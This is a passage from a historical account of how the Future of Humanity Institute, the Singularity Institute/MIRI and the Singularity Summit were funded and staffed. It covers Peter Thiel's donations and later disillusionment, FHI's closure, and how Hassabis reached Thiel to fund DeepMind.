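Whom FHI kept may have mattered as much as whom it hired. Bostrom hired on contracts of two or three years, partly because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it took on. The short contracts let Bostrom take risks on unusual candidates and gave him repeated chances to keep those who shared his idea of what was important, whether or not they had ever read the list.

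### Working with Yudkowsky

FHI launched *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future, in November 2006. Hanson and Yudkowsky became its main writers. Yudkowsky had not finished school and had no university post, but he was now publishing his essays on an Oxford institute's blog. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community website on reasoning that grew out of the blog, and *Overcoming Bias* later became Hanson's personal blog.

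Two years after launching the blog, FHI gave Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's researcher, more conventional credentials. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a longtime FHI associate, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) for Oxford University Press, and Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. One covered the mental biases that distort people's judgement of very large risks, and the other covered AI as a source of both danger and help. He also spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford that year. James Martin, FHI's main donor, attended too, but nothing suggests that he gave Yudkowsky any money.

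Bostrom and Yudkowsky then co-wrote a paper, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. Ough dates the paper to 2011, while Bostrom dates the published handbook to 2014. Ough considers the paper the point at which Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia, but the earlier chapters fit that description at least as well, since a university press had published them several years before.

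The two institutes continued to work together. Their staff met over breakfast in Oxford in December 2012 to discuss future plans, a month before the Singularity Institute became MIRI. In 2013 Bostrom published "Why We Need Friendly AI" with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. In 2015 Armstrong, Yudkowsky and two others from MIRI published a paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that does not resist correction.

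The link between Oxford and the Singularity Institute is therefore one of the best documented in the network. It consists of publications and meetings, and none of the grants that Sandberg and Bostrom list passed between the two bodies. Yudkowsky gained an academic outlet, and Bostrom gained a collaborator who had spent years on a problem that few academics were willing to work on.

### Where FHI's income came from

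Even with Martin's gift, the institute still had to raise money. Its first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. Bostrom puts the grant at $3 million, but that was split among several partners, and FHI shared Oxford's part with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The institute delivered the promised papers on cognitive enhancement and tried to keep some time free for what its staff really wanted to study. Enhancement was the only transhumanist subject that could readily get public money, and it was FHI's main focus for a few years.

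Someone at the institute wrote in a LessWrong comment, which Sandberg quotes, that without enough private donations "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that some of the resulting work was less relevant. The commenter worried that donors would then hold this work against the institute.

The clearest case was an insurance project. The reinsurance company Amlin noticed that much of its industry relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophes, so one error could hurt many firms at once. It paid FHI £900,000 between 2013 and 2016 to study this risk, and in 2015 the collaboration produced a system for scoring it. Sandberg found the work absorbing, according to Ough, but he concedes in his own history that it was not a natural fit and that FHI later handed it to others.

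The Oxford Martin School stopped funding the institute directly in 2012, according to the School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. By then the School had agreed to pay for a separate programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The School had new money because Martin had offered another $50 million if others matched it, and within a year 30 donors, including the financier George Soros, had pledged at least $1 million each.

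The table combines the sums that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the main sources. It leaves out ENHANCE, because FHI's share is unknown.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through his School | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Impacts of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £900,000 | Systemic risk in insurance |
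| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Various |
| 2015–2020 | European Research Council | £1,531,000 | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2015–2019 | Future of Life Institute | £284,000 | AI research |
| 2016–2026 | Leverhulme Trust | £2 million | Research grant |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | Unrestricted research |

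Sandberg estimates that, up to 2016, 60% of the institute's funding came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These percentages evidently exclude the research grants. Most of the private donors are anonymous, so some may have been Extropians or LessWrong readers. Even if all of them were, the other 80% of this money came from two organizations outside the circle.

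FHI's funding grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He had set out in 2009 to write a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. In 2015 FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, in a grant round that Musk had funded. Bostrom's list includes only the £284,000 in the table, perhaps because part of the $1.8 million went to work shared with Cambridge University.

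The next funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its two grants came to £14.9 million, about 65% of the total in the table and more than three times what Martin, his School, Amlin and the private donors had given in FHI's first decade. The second grant was the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. FHI now had the large funder that the writer on LessWrong had wanted, one that shared its aims and let it choose its own subjects. But FHI never managed to spend much of the money, because the Faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them.

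### Where its people went

FHI's staff had already begun founding other organisations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. Dafoe's AI governance group, which began in 2017, grew into FHI's largest team. It left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

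Other alumni went into research on AI itself. Katja Grace, with Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, which surveys experts on when they expect particular advances. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Ough counts dozens of former staff at the leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

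Working at FHI doesn't show that the institute caused what someone did afterwards, because it brought in people who were already interested in these questions, and some stayed only briefly. The evidence of FHI's influence is stronger for the governance centre, because FHI built the team, housed it for four years and raised money for it. A member of FHI's staff also did much of the work of founding the Cambridge centre, though other people supplied the idea and the backing.

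After the closure, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm, and Ord went to Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI, and Bostrom set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

### The freeze, the email and the closure

FHI's trouble with the university was visible before the pandemic. In 2019 its staff listed things that might end the institute, and many were administrative difficulties. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, with occasional exceptions. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

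By January 2023, Émile Torres, a critic and former supporter of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), had found a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom had said he thought it was true that black people are less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how others would hear that claim. Bostrom expected the message to come out, so he published it himself with an apology dated 9 January, and Sandberg circulated it on Twitter.

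In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had already apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and that he would leave the debate to others. Critics took both documents as evidence that longtermism had racist and eugenic roots. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague told Ough that it was "insensitive".

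Bostrom also played down the list, describing it as an unmoderated forum where he had "occasionally posted" as a student. By then he had good reason to distance himself from it, but his posts from 1997 and 1998 show that he was more active than the apology suggests.

The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere. He went back to work, but late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

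The two sides explain the closure differently. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg describes gradual suffocation and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a successful forecasting project early in the pandemic, told Ough that he had to abandon its expansion because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant.

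Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

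Several insiders partly blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research before relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the Faculty, and Bostrom thought the episode set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics. At one point FHI asked Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the institute's income, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. This did not win FHI better terms, and staff told Ough that it was badly received.

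The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it, though it may have made the Faculty less willing to rescue the institute afterwards. Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the decision, and by his account the university said no. Hostility to the subject doesn't fully explain what happened either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill and studied similar questions, outlived FHI in the same Faculty. According to Ough, its work was easier for other academics to recognise. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, similarly said that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

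## Peter Thiel and other early patrons

Bostrom found his rich donor in 2005, and by spring 2006 the Singularity Institute had one too, Peter Thiel, a San Francisco investor who had co-founded the payment company PayPal. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, puts Thiel's share of PayPal's 2002 sale to eBay at about $55 million. In 2004 Thiel bought a tenth of Facebook for $500,000, and by 2014 that investment had brought him more than $1 billion in cash.

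### How Thiel came to the institute

Thiel is not among the known members of the Extropians list, though he would have agreed with much of what its members wrote. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview from the institute's 2007 conference, he called himself "a rather staunch libertarian" and said that PayPal had set out to lessen governments' control over money. He expected to live to between 100 and 120, and complained that government interference was slowing the technologies that might help people live longer. But when the interviewer asked whether he was a transhumanist, he objected to the label because he thought it suggested running away from being human.

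By April 2006 Thiel was advising the institute as well as giving it money. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life extension blog Fight Aging!, treated this as the high point of Tyler Emerson's work as executive director. Emerson wrote in to say that he was not solely responsible, and that Thiel had become involved partly because the institute's vision and objectives, and especially Yudkowsky's work, impressed him.

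Emerson was raising money for the research, so he had an interest in saying it was what attracted Thiel. But he was also turning down credit that the blog had offered him, and Thiel gave a similar explanation the next year, telling Reason that the institute was "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". Neither man described how Thiel first heard of Yudkowsky, so the Extropians' part in the introduction remains unknown.

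Fight Aging! said Thiel's name would count for a lot with other rich people, because they regarded him as an excellent judge of where technology was going. This was a big change for an institute that had been trying to raise a subsistence salary two years earlier.

### What he gave

Thiel's first known gift was $100,000 in matching money in 2006. His share of the next year's match is less certain. In May 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 challenge, and both Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) named Thiel as the backer. But the institute thanked "matching fund donors", in the plural, in its announcement, and the usual account is that Thiel put up half.

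Even half would have been $200,000, but Brandon Reinhart's review of the tax returns, *SIAI*, gives Thiel's 2007 contribution as $125,000. The appeal may have fallen short, since a donor who matches gifts pays only as much as others give. He may also have paid part of the match in another year.

For three periods it is possible to compare his gifts with the institute's other income, although the comparison is a little different each time.

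| Period | Thiel's gift | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $125,000 | $323,000 from the three largest donors | 39% |
| Year to February 2011 | $250,000 | $500,000 to $700,000 in total income | 36% to 50% |
| 2014 | $250,000 | $1,237,556 in contributions | 20% |

The middle row comes from notes that GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, took during a conversation with the institute, and its figures are evidently rounded. ProPublica lists $756,002 in contributions to the institute for 2010, and if Thiel's gift fell entirely in that year, his share was 33%. Either way, he was paying for a large part of the organisation. Its expenses were about $500,000 a year, and his gift would have covered all four full-time salaries in GiveWell's notes, which total $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky.

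Thiel reportedly gave about $1.6 million in total. The gifts described here add up to $725,000, so more than half of the total must have come in other years or in payments that are harder to trace. MIRI still lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000.

### The other large donors

In 2007 Robert Zahra gave $123,000, almost as much as Thiel, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Reinhart attributed the growth in the institute's income from 2006 to new contributions from big donors like these. After reading the returns, he admitted he had been wrong to expect an organisation living on small gifts from futurists and rationalists. In the discussion below his review, Louie Helm of the institute was trying to push its Facebook appeal past $10,000 after it had stalled at $9,606.

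The institute reported the theft of $118,803 in 2009, only slightly less than Thiel had given in 2007, and was seeking restitution when Reinhart wrote. A commenter on the review who knew something of the institute's financial controls said that its directors now watched the bank accounts online and that the board had changed a lot. It consisted of three major recent donors, Yudkowsky, and Michael Vassar, who was then on the staff.

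Donors therefore held a majority on the board. This looks like the "nightmare scenario" in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, except that some donors took the singularity very seriously. Edwin Evans, the institute's main supporter in the spring of 2004, was still an unpaid board member in 2024, according to ProPublica's copies of the returns.

### Ageing, sea cities and the 2010 dinner

The institute was one of Thiel's smaller causes. In September 2006, the year he first gave to the institute, he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). The foundation's founder, Aubrey de Grey, believed medicine could postpone ageing, perhaps indefinitely. *Reason* magazine describes the promise as a matching grant, so Thiel may have paid less.

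In 2008 Thiel co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which aimed to build floating cities outside the control of existing governments. doc.surf's *Thiel Foundation*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, cites a press release announcing a $250,000 grant and an offer to match another $100,000. By 2014 he was less enthusiastic. He told Parloff that seasteading was "quite hard to do, both technologically and culturally", and Parloff noticed that he spoke of it almost in the past tense.

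Thiel brought several of these causes together in December 2010, at a dinner at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts. Eight organisations each presented for about five minutes to about 200 wealthy guests. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* lists Foresight, the Singularity Institute and Humanity Plus (the renamed World Transhumanist Association) among the eight. All three came from the circle around the Extropians or had long shared members with it. The other five were the X Prize Foundation, Singularity University, the Santa Fe Institute, the Seasteading Institute and de Grey's newer organisation, the SENS Foundation.

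Thiel's foundation offered to match each guest's gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. With 200 guests, the foundation could have owed each group $200,000. Xconomy's report appeared the day after the event, too early to know what anyone had given.

Thiel admitted to his guests that the eight agendas might sound "really weird and really strange". He argued that anything nobody has done before will look weird, so weirdness was no reason to avoid them. Thiel seemed not to mind looking foolish, unlike the foundation committees Yudkowsky had complained about, and he was inviting 200 of his friends to join him.

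That autumn he had also announced what became the Thiel Fellowship. A flyer from the Thiel Foundation (2010) offered $100,000 over two years to each of 20 people under 20. It promised mentors from organisations "such as Facebook, Paypal, and the Singularity Institute". The Institute was then a nonprofit with four full-time staff. The fellowship quickly became his most controversial project because it paid young people to leave college. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, called it "the single most misdirected philanthropy in this decade". The investor Marc Andreessen told Parloff that critics were overreacting to a scheme for 20 people a year.

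By 2014 these programmes were far larger than Thiel's support for AI research. The table groups the Thiel Foundation's 2014 grants, as listed in its *Return of Private Foundation* (2015).

| Recipients in 2014 | Amount | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 Thiel fellows | $2,025,438 | 25.4% |
| Science start-ups (Breakout Labs) | $1,616,000 | 20.3% |
| Work on the philosopher René Girard | $728,983 | 9.2% |
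| SENS and Methuselah foundations | $700,000 | 8.8% |
| Leverage Research | $400,000 | 5.0% |
| MIRI | $250,000 | 3.1% |
| Seasteading Institute | $216,983 | 2.7% |
| Others | $2,027,400 | 25.5% |

Thiel provided a fifth of MIRI's contributions that year, but this was only about 3% of his foundation's grants. He gave nearly three times as much to scholars and churches interested in Girard, whose theory of imitation had fascinated Thiel since college. Leverage Research, a nonprofit with ties to the LessWrong community, also received more than MIRI.

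Two of the fellows paid in 2014 were later important to AI safety. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and later gave large sums to MIRI, and Christopher Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The payments tie both men to Thiel's funding, but don't show that the fellowship gave either man his interest in AI.

### What he thought he was buying

Thiel explained his giving most fully to Reason in 2007. He wanted to support worthwhile causes that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread over all of humanity and might take 20, 30 or 40 years to arrive. He said companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities might find the work too unconventional or a poor fit for a political agenda. He thought such causes might be the only part of philanthropy short of money, and called the institute "a great example" of one.

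This argument does not depend on the singularity being likely. Thiel refused to give it a probability because it would happen only once and nobody could run the experiment. He pointed out that nobody early in the twentieth century could have estimated the probability of a communist revolution either, yet people would have been wise to worry about one.

He was much more definite about speed. His interviewer brought up Bill Joy, the former chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them instead, and that only "a totalitarian world-state" could enforce a ban everywhere. He therefore wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard".

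The institute's founders had reasoned in much the same way about nanotechnology in 2000, but by 2004 their policy was not to start any dangerous project without proof that it would turn out well. A donor could support both positions for a while, because if the right people were going to build the machine first, somebody had to work out how to make it safe. Thiel told Reason that he wanted to keep the course of technology positive. The 2007 challenge was for "safe, stable self-improving systems", wording that suited both positions.

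But the two positions conflict over what to do if the safety research fails. The institute's policy would require it to wait, whereas Thiel thought waiting would hand the technology to worse people. A speaker biography from SMU, a Texas university, described him as funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". He may well have thought he was backing an AI project, although the institute was spending much of his money on theory, teaching and conferences.

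By 2014 he had added another test for his gifts, telling Parloff that a good cause should do some good in itself and also draw attention to "a broader set of issues". He now cared most about stagnation. He argued that since the 1970s computing had advanced enormously while energy, transport and medicine had disappointed. Funding an institute that warned technology might move too fast would draw attention to the opposite concern.

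### How they parted

Thiel's last clearly recorded gift was the $250,000 in 2014. He later described his disappointment in a talk at the Oxford Union, excerpted in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He said that when he got involved, around 2003, people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but were still optimistic, and the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". By 2015, its people no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast. He said the project had become a kind of "escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from transhumanist to Luddite.

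He felt that Yudkowsky had confirmed this in an April 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (making an AI pursue the goals people intend) and should try to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel read part of the post aloud to his audience.

Thiel's account is right about the direction of the change but unreliable about its timing. The institute had put safety first by 2004, two years before his first known gift, and the people he was supporting in 2006 were already afraid. In April of that year, in the comments on the same Fight Aging! post that Emerson corrected, a reader called Kip Werking complained that the institute was far too confident. Michael Anissimov, its advocacy director until then or shortly before, answered that "everyone is horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster".

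He had some excuse for missing it. Werking replied by quoting the institute's website, where it still promised "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and Emerson conceded that some of the pages were four or five years out of date. A busy donor who believed in acceleration could have read them and thought the institute shared his goal. The difference mattered less while powerful AI seemed distant and nobody at the institute was asking others to stop building it. Once Yudkowsky became convinced that AI would kill everyone, the two men's goals were no longer compatible.

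The 1999 plan predicted that the donors would lose their nerve, but a donor later accused the founder of doing so.

Money may also have played a part. Contributions to MIRI grew to $1.6 million in 2015 and $5.8 million in 2017, so it could manage without Thiel. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* shows his foundation's charitable spending falling from $11.2 million in 2014 to $3.4 million in 2024. Its six largest recipients in 2024, as listed in Grantable's *The Thiel Foundation*, include DonorsTrust, with $427,000, and several religious or Girardian groups, but no one working on AI risk. The SENS Foundation and the Seasteading Institute are also missing. Disappointment with Yudkowsky can't explain why those two dropped off the list, so it may not fully explain MIRI's absence either.

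### What Thiel has said since

Thiel has continued to criticise his former beneficiaries. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Political Theology* (2024), he compared effective altruists and the rationalists of the Bay Area to Calvinists, because they claim to reason well while believing that their minds are hopelessly faulty. He said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously", but complained that people who list existential risks leave out "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found at least as scary as the rest.

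He applied this to AI policy that August in a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes part of it. Thiel granted that AI companies' promises were probably propaganda and that the technology could go badly wrong. But he thought the remedy he attributed to effective altruists, global control over the computing power used for AI, sounded "even worse". He thought effective altruists were winning the arguments "this time around", and he expected governments to regulate AI as heavily as medicines. Regulators, he said, had been very effective at stopping progress.

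He sympathised with them a little. He said that if Silicon Valley's most positive story was one in which humans went to the glue factory like old horses, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too". In a Hoover Institution interview, he agreed that scientific advances are at least double-edged, but still placed himself in the accelerationist camp.

Thiel had already made the political objection in 2007, when he told Reason that only a world-state could stop dangerous technologies, and he went on giving the institute money for at least another seven years. The difference now was that people in and around the institute wanted governments to intervene. By October 2025 he was putting the objection in religious terms. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins 2025) quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". He had explained the connection in the 2024 conversation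 with Tyler Cowen, where the Antichrist stood for the totalitarian world government that frightened people might accept to escape Armageddon.

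## The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

Max More spoke at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, ten days after the Extropy Institute announced its closure. Peter Thiel was one of the moderators. The Summit took place every year until 2012. It is the best-documented of this network's shared venues, because the talk titles survive for all seven years, as do most of the recordings.

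### A free day at Stanford

The first Summit lasted one day and was free. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians list a month beforehand, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, and told subscribers to reply quickly because seats were filling fast. Ray Kurzweil was to give the keynote, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben was to appear from Maine on a life-size 3D display.

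The release gave a question for each main speaker. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would help reduce or eliminate existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. The Singularity Institute's founders had started in 2000 with much the same hope that it would. Yudkowsky's question was how to shape the "intelligence explosion" for the benefit of humanity.

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies the relationship between people and computers, officially hosted the summit. The summit had six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. Two freshmen had founded the Stanford association in 2004 as a chapter of the World Transhumanist Association. The release gave no amounts, so it doesn't show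 who paid for what.

Accounts of who founded the Summit differ. MIRI's archive page, *Singularity Summit*, names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. When Fight Aging! called the institute the principal driving force in April 2006, Tyler Emerson replied that this was only "partially accurate". He said the Summit was "a Stanford event organized by the Symbolic Systems Program" and the institute was one of the co-sponsors. A press release from Singularity University (2012), which later bought the conference, credits the Singularity Institute in its opening paragraph and Kurzweil and Thiel in a later one.

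These versions are fairly easy to reconcile. Each of the three supposed founders had an organisation among the co-sponsors, and Emerson was a moderator and the first press contact listed on the release. The institute probably did much of the work under Stanford's name. It also had a good reason to put Stanford first in 2006, since a university would reassure speakers who had never heard of the institute.

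### A paid weekend

The conference stayed in the Bay Area through 2008, then alternated between New York and San Francisco, usually over two days. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. By the summer of 2012 the price was $635 and about to rise again, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*, put attendance at the 2009 Summit in New York at more than 800. MIRI's archive page also gives "over 800" as the usual figure, while the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives about 1,000. The figures may describe different years, and "over 800" could loosely mean 1,000. But the institute was promoting itself in the plan, so the lower number is safer.

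If 800 people had each paid $498 for a ticket in 2009, the institute would have taken in about $398,000, or 63% of the $631,794 in gross receipts that its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, reported to GiveWell for that year. The real share was probably lower, because speakers and staff are unlikely to have paid and some of the audience may have bought cheaper tickets. The institute's staff described the Summit as only slightly "revenue-positive", so very little of the money was left after expenses.

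The institute gained access to academics. Michael Vassar, its president from 2009, built relationships with the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute after him, credited him with these relationships in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). All three spoke at a Summit, Chalmers and Marcus in 2009 and Tegmark in 2011. Muehlhauser thought Chalmers's two papers on the singularity had introduced the subject to mainstream philosophers.

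Investors also came, including two hedge fund managers who told Myers over lunch in New York that they had flown in from London for the weekend because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Working computer scientists were harder to attract. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, told her that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

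### Who was on the programme

The published programmes make it possible to measure how far the Summit depended on the older circles. MIRI's archive names 14 people for 2006, including the three who introduced the day, and 18 for 2012. In the count below, a person has a tie if, before that year's Summit, they had done at least one of the following:

- posted to the Extropians list or spoken at an Extro conference
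- worked for, advised or given money to the Extropy Institute, the Foresight Institute or the Singularity Institute, or a project that one of them had started

An appearance at an earlier Summit does not count, since it would turn every returning guest into an insider.

| | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Extropian or Foresight tie | Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil, More, Peterson, Yudkowsky | Hanson, Kurzweil |
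| Singularity Institute tie only | Emerson, Thiel | Galef, Muehlhauser, Tallinn |
| No known tie | Davies, Doctorow, Hofstadter, McKibben, Smart, Thrun | Armstrong, Avey, Deming, Grandin, Kahneman, Labenz, Mitchell, Norvig, Olah, Pinker, Vinge, Wilbanks, Zimmer |
| Share with a tie | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

Thiel only just qualifies for 2006. He had been matching gifts since December 2005 and joined the institute's board of advisers in February, according to Timelines. Julia Galef qualifies for 2012 because she spoke for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that the institute had created and was then spinning off.

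The share of people on the programme with ties to the Extropians, Foresight or the Singularity Institute fell by half between 2006 and 2012, entirely because fewer had Extropian or Foresight ties. Six people had those ties in 2006 and two in 2012, while the number tied only to the Singularity Institute rose from two to three. Drexler, Bostrom and More appear in the archive only for 2006. Kurzweil appears every year, and Yudkowsky in five of the seven years.

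A few of the classifications are debatable. The 2006 press release lists the investor Steve Jurvetson as a speaker and leaves out Todd Davies of Stanford, but neither has a known tie, so the result is the same. Three cases from 2012 are harder. Vernor Vinge was the subject of Hanson's 1998 debate on the list and was due to reply to it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented a study of AI predictions he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Nathan Labenz, who opened the conference, shares the married name of Amy Willey, who organised it. Counting all three as insiders would raise the 2012 share to 8 of 18, or 44%, still lower than in 2006.

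The archive is also incomplete. MIRI says each Summit had about 25 speakers, so several are missing from the 2012 list. With numbers this small, a handful of names could change the percentages considerably.

The newcomers were mostly people who already had large audiences, such as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the animal scientist Temple Grandin. Talks covered personal genomics, viruses and health data as well as AI. The range of speakers and topics was probably due partly to the $635 ticket price. An event with only Extropian speakers could fill an auditorium if it was free, but hundreds of people were unlikely to pay that much to hear arguments they could read on a mailing list.

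It also meant that a place on the programme was weaker evidence of what a speaker believed. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, complained to the institute's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with it through events like the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission.

### How DeepMind reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, was one of the outsiders on the 2010 programme. He was about to start an AI company, DeepMind, with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the human brain can.

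Legg already had a link to the Extropians. In the early 2000s he worked at a company called a2i2 with Peter Voss, who later spoke at the 2007 Summit, and with a writer who now uses the name Axios. *The Future Is Extropian*, a summary of an essay by Axios, gives 2001 to 2003 as Axios's time there. Axios had administered the Extropians list in 1996 and was a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004. Legg therefore had a close colleague at the centre of the movement, but that doesn't make him an Extropian. The source calls for some caution because Axios was arguing that much of modern technology descends from the Extropians, and *The Future Is Extropian* itself questions how much of the essay was "credit-claiming".

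Legg had met Yudkowsky by 2010 at the latest, when both sat on a Summit panel about narrow and general intelligence with Ben Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby. MIRI's archive has the recording. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that all three DeepMind founders had a connection to Yudkowsky.

Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a long article in the magazine *1843*. He gave a talk on how AI researchers should learn from the brain. One existing approach was to write down all the rules for thinking, and another was to copy the brain's physical networks. Hassabis proposed a middle course of studying the brain's general methods and reproducing those. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo, the first public mention of the company.

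But Hodson calls the lecture an "alibi". What Hassabis really wanted was a minute with Thiel.

Thiel was a promising target. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. He also told the audience that the financial crisis was really a crisis of technology, because people had borrowed against future growth that wasn't going to happen. Hodson describes him as the man who funded the conference. This is not quite accurate, since the Summit was covering its own costs by then, but Thiel was paying for a third or more of the institute that ran it.

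Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis had once been the world's second-best chess player in his age group and knew that Thiel loved the game. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel decided to invest during the first meeting, although he had never invested outside the United States.

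Hassabis says he prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year. Hodson says Hassabis spent a year seeking the invitation to the Summit. Both may well be describing the same year, in which Hassabis sought the invitation as a way to reach Thiel.

Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky made the introduction, as does a profile of him reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Both articles come from *The New York Times*, so the second is only weak confirmation of the first, and Hodson doesn't mention Yudkowsky. But the report is easy to believe, because Thiel had been supporting Yudkowsky's work for more than four years and the two had appeared on a panel with Aubrey de Grey at the 2009 Summit.

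Thiel and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. This was 70% of the £2 million that DeepMind initially raised, and more than the roughly $1.6 million that Thiel reportedly gave the Singularity Institute over the years. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson, the early investors made a return of 5,000%. At that rate, Thiel's first investment would have been worth about $115 million. Thiel had expected no return on his donations to the institute, but he made this investment in someone he had met through it.

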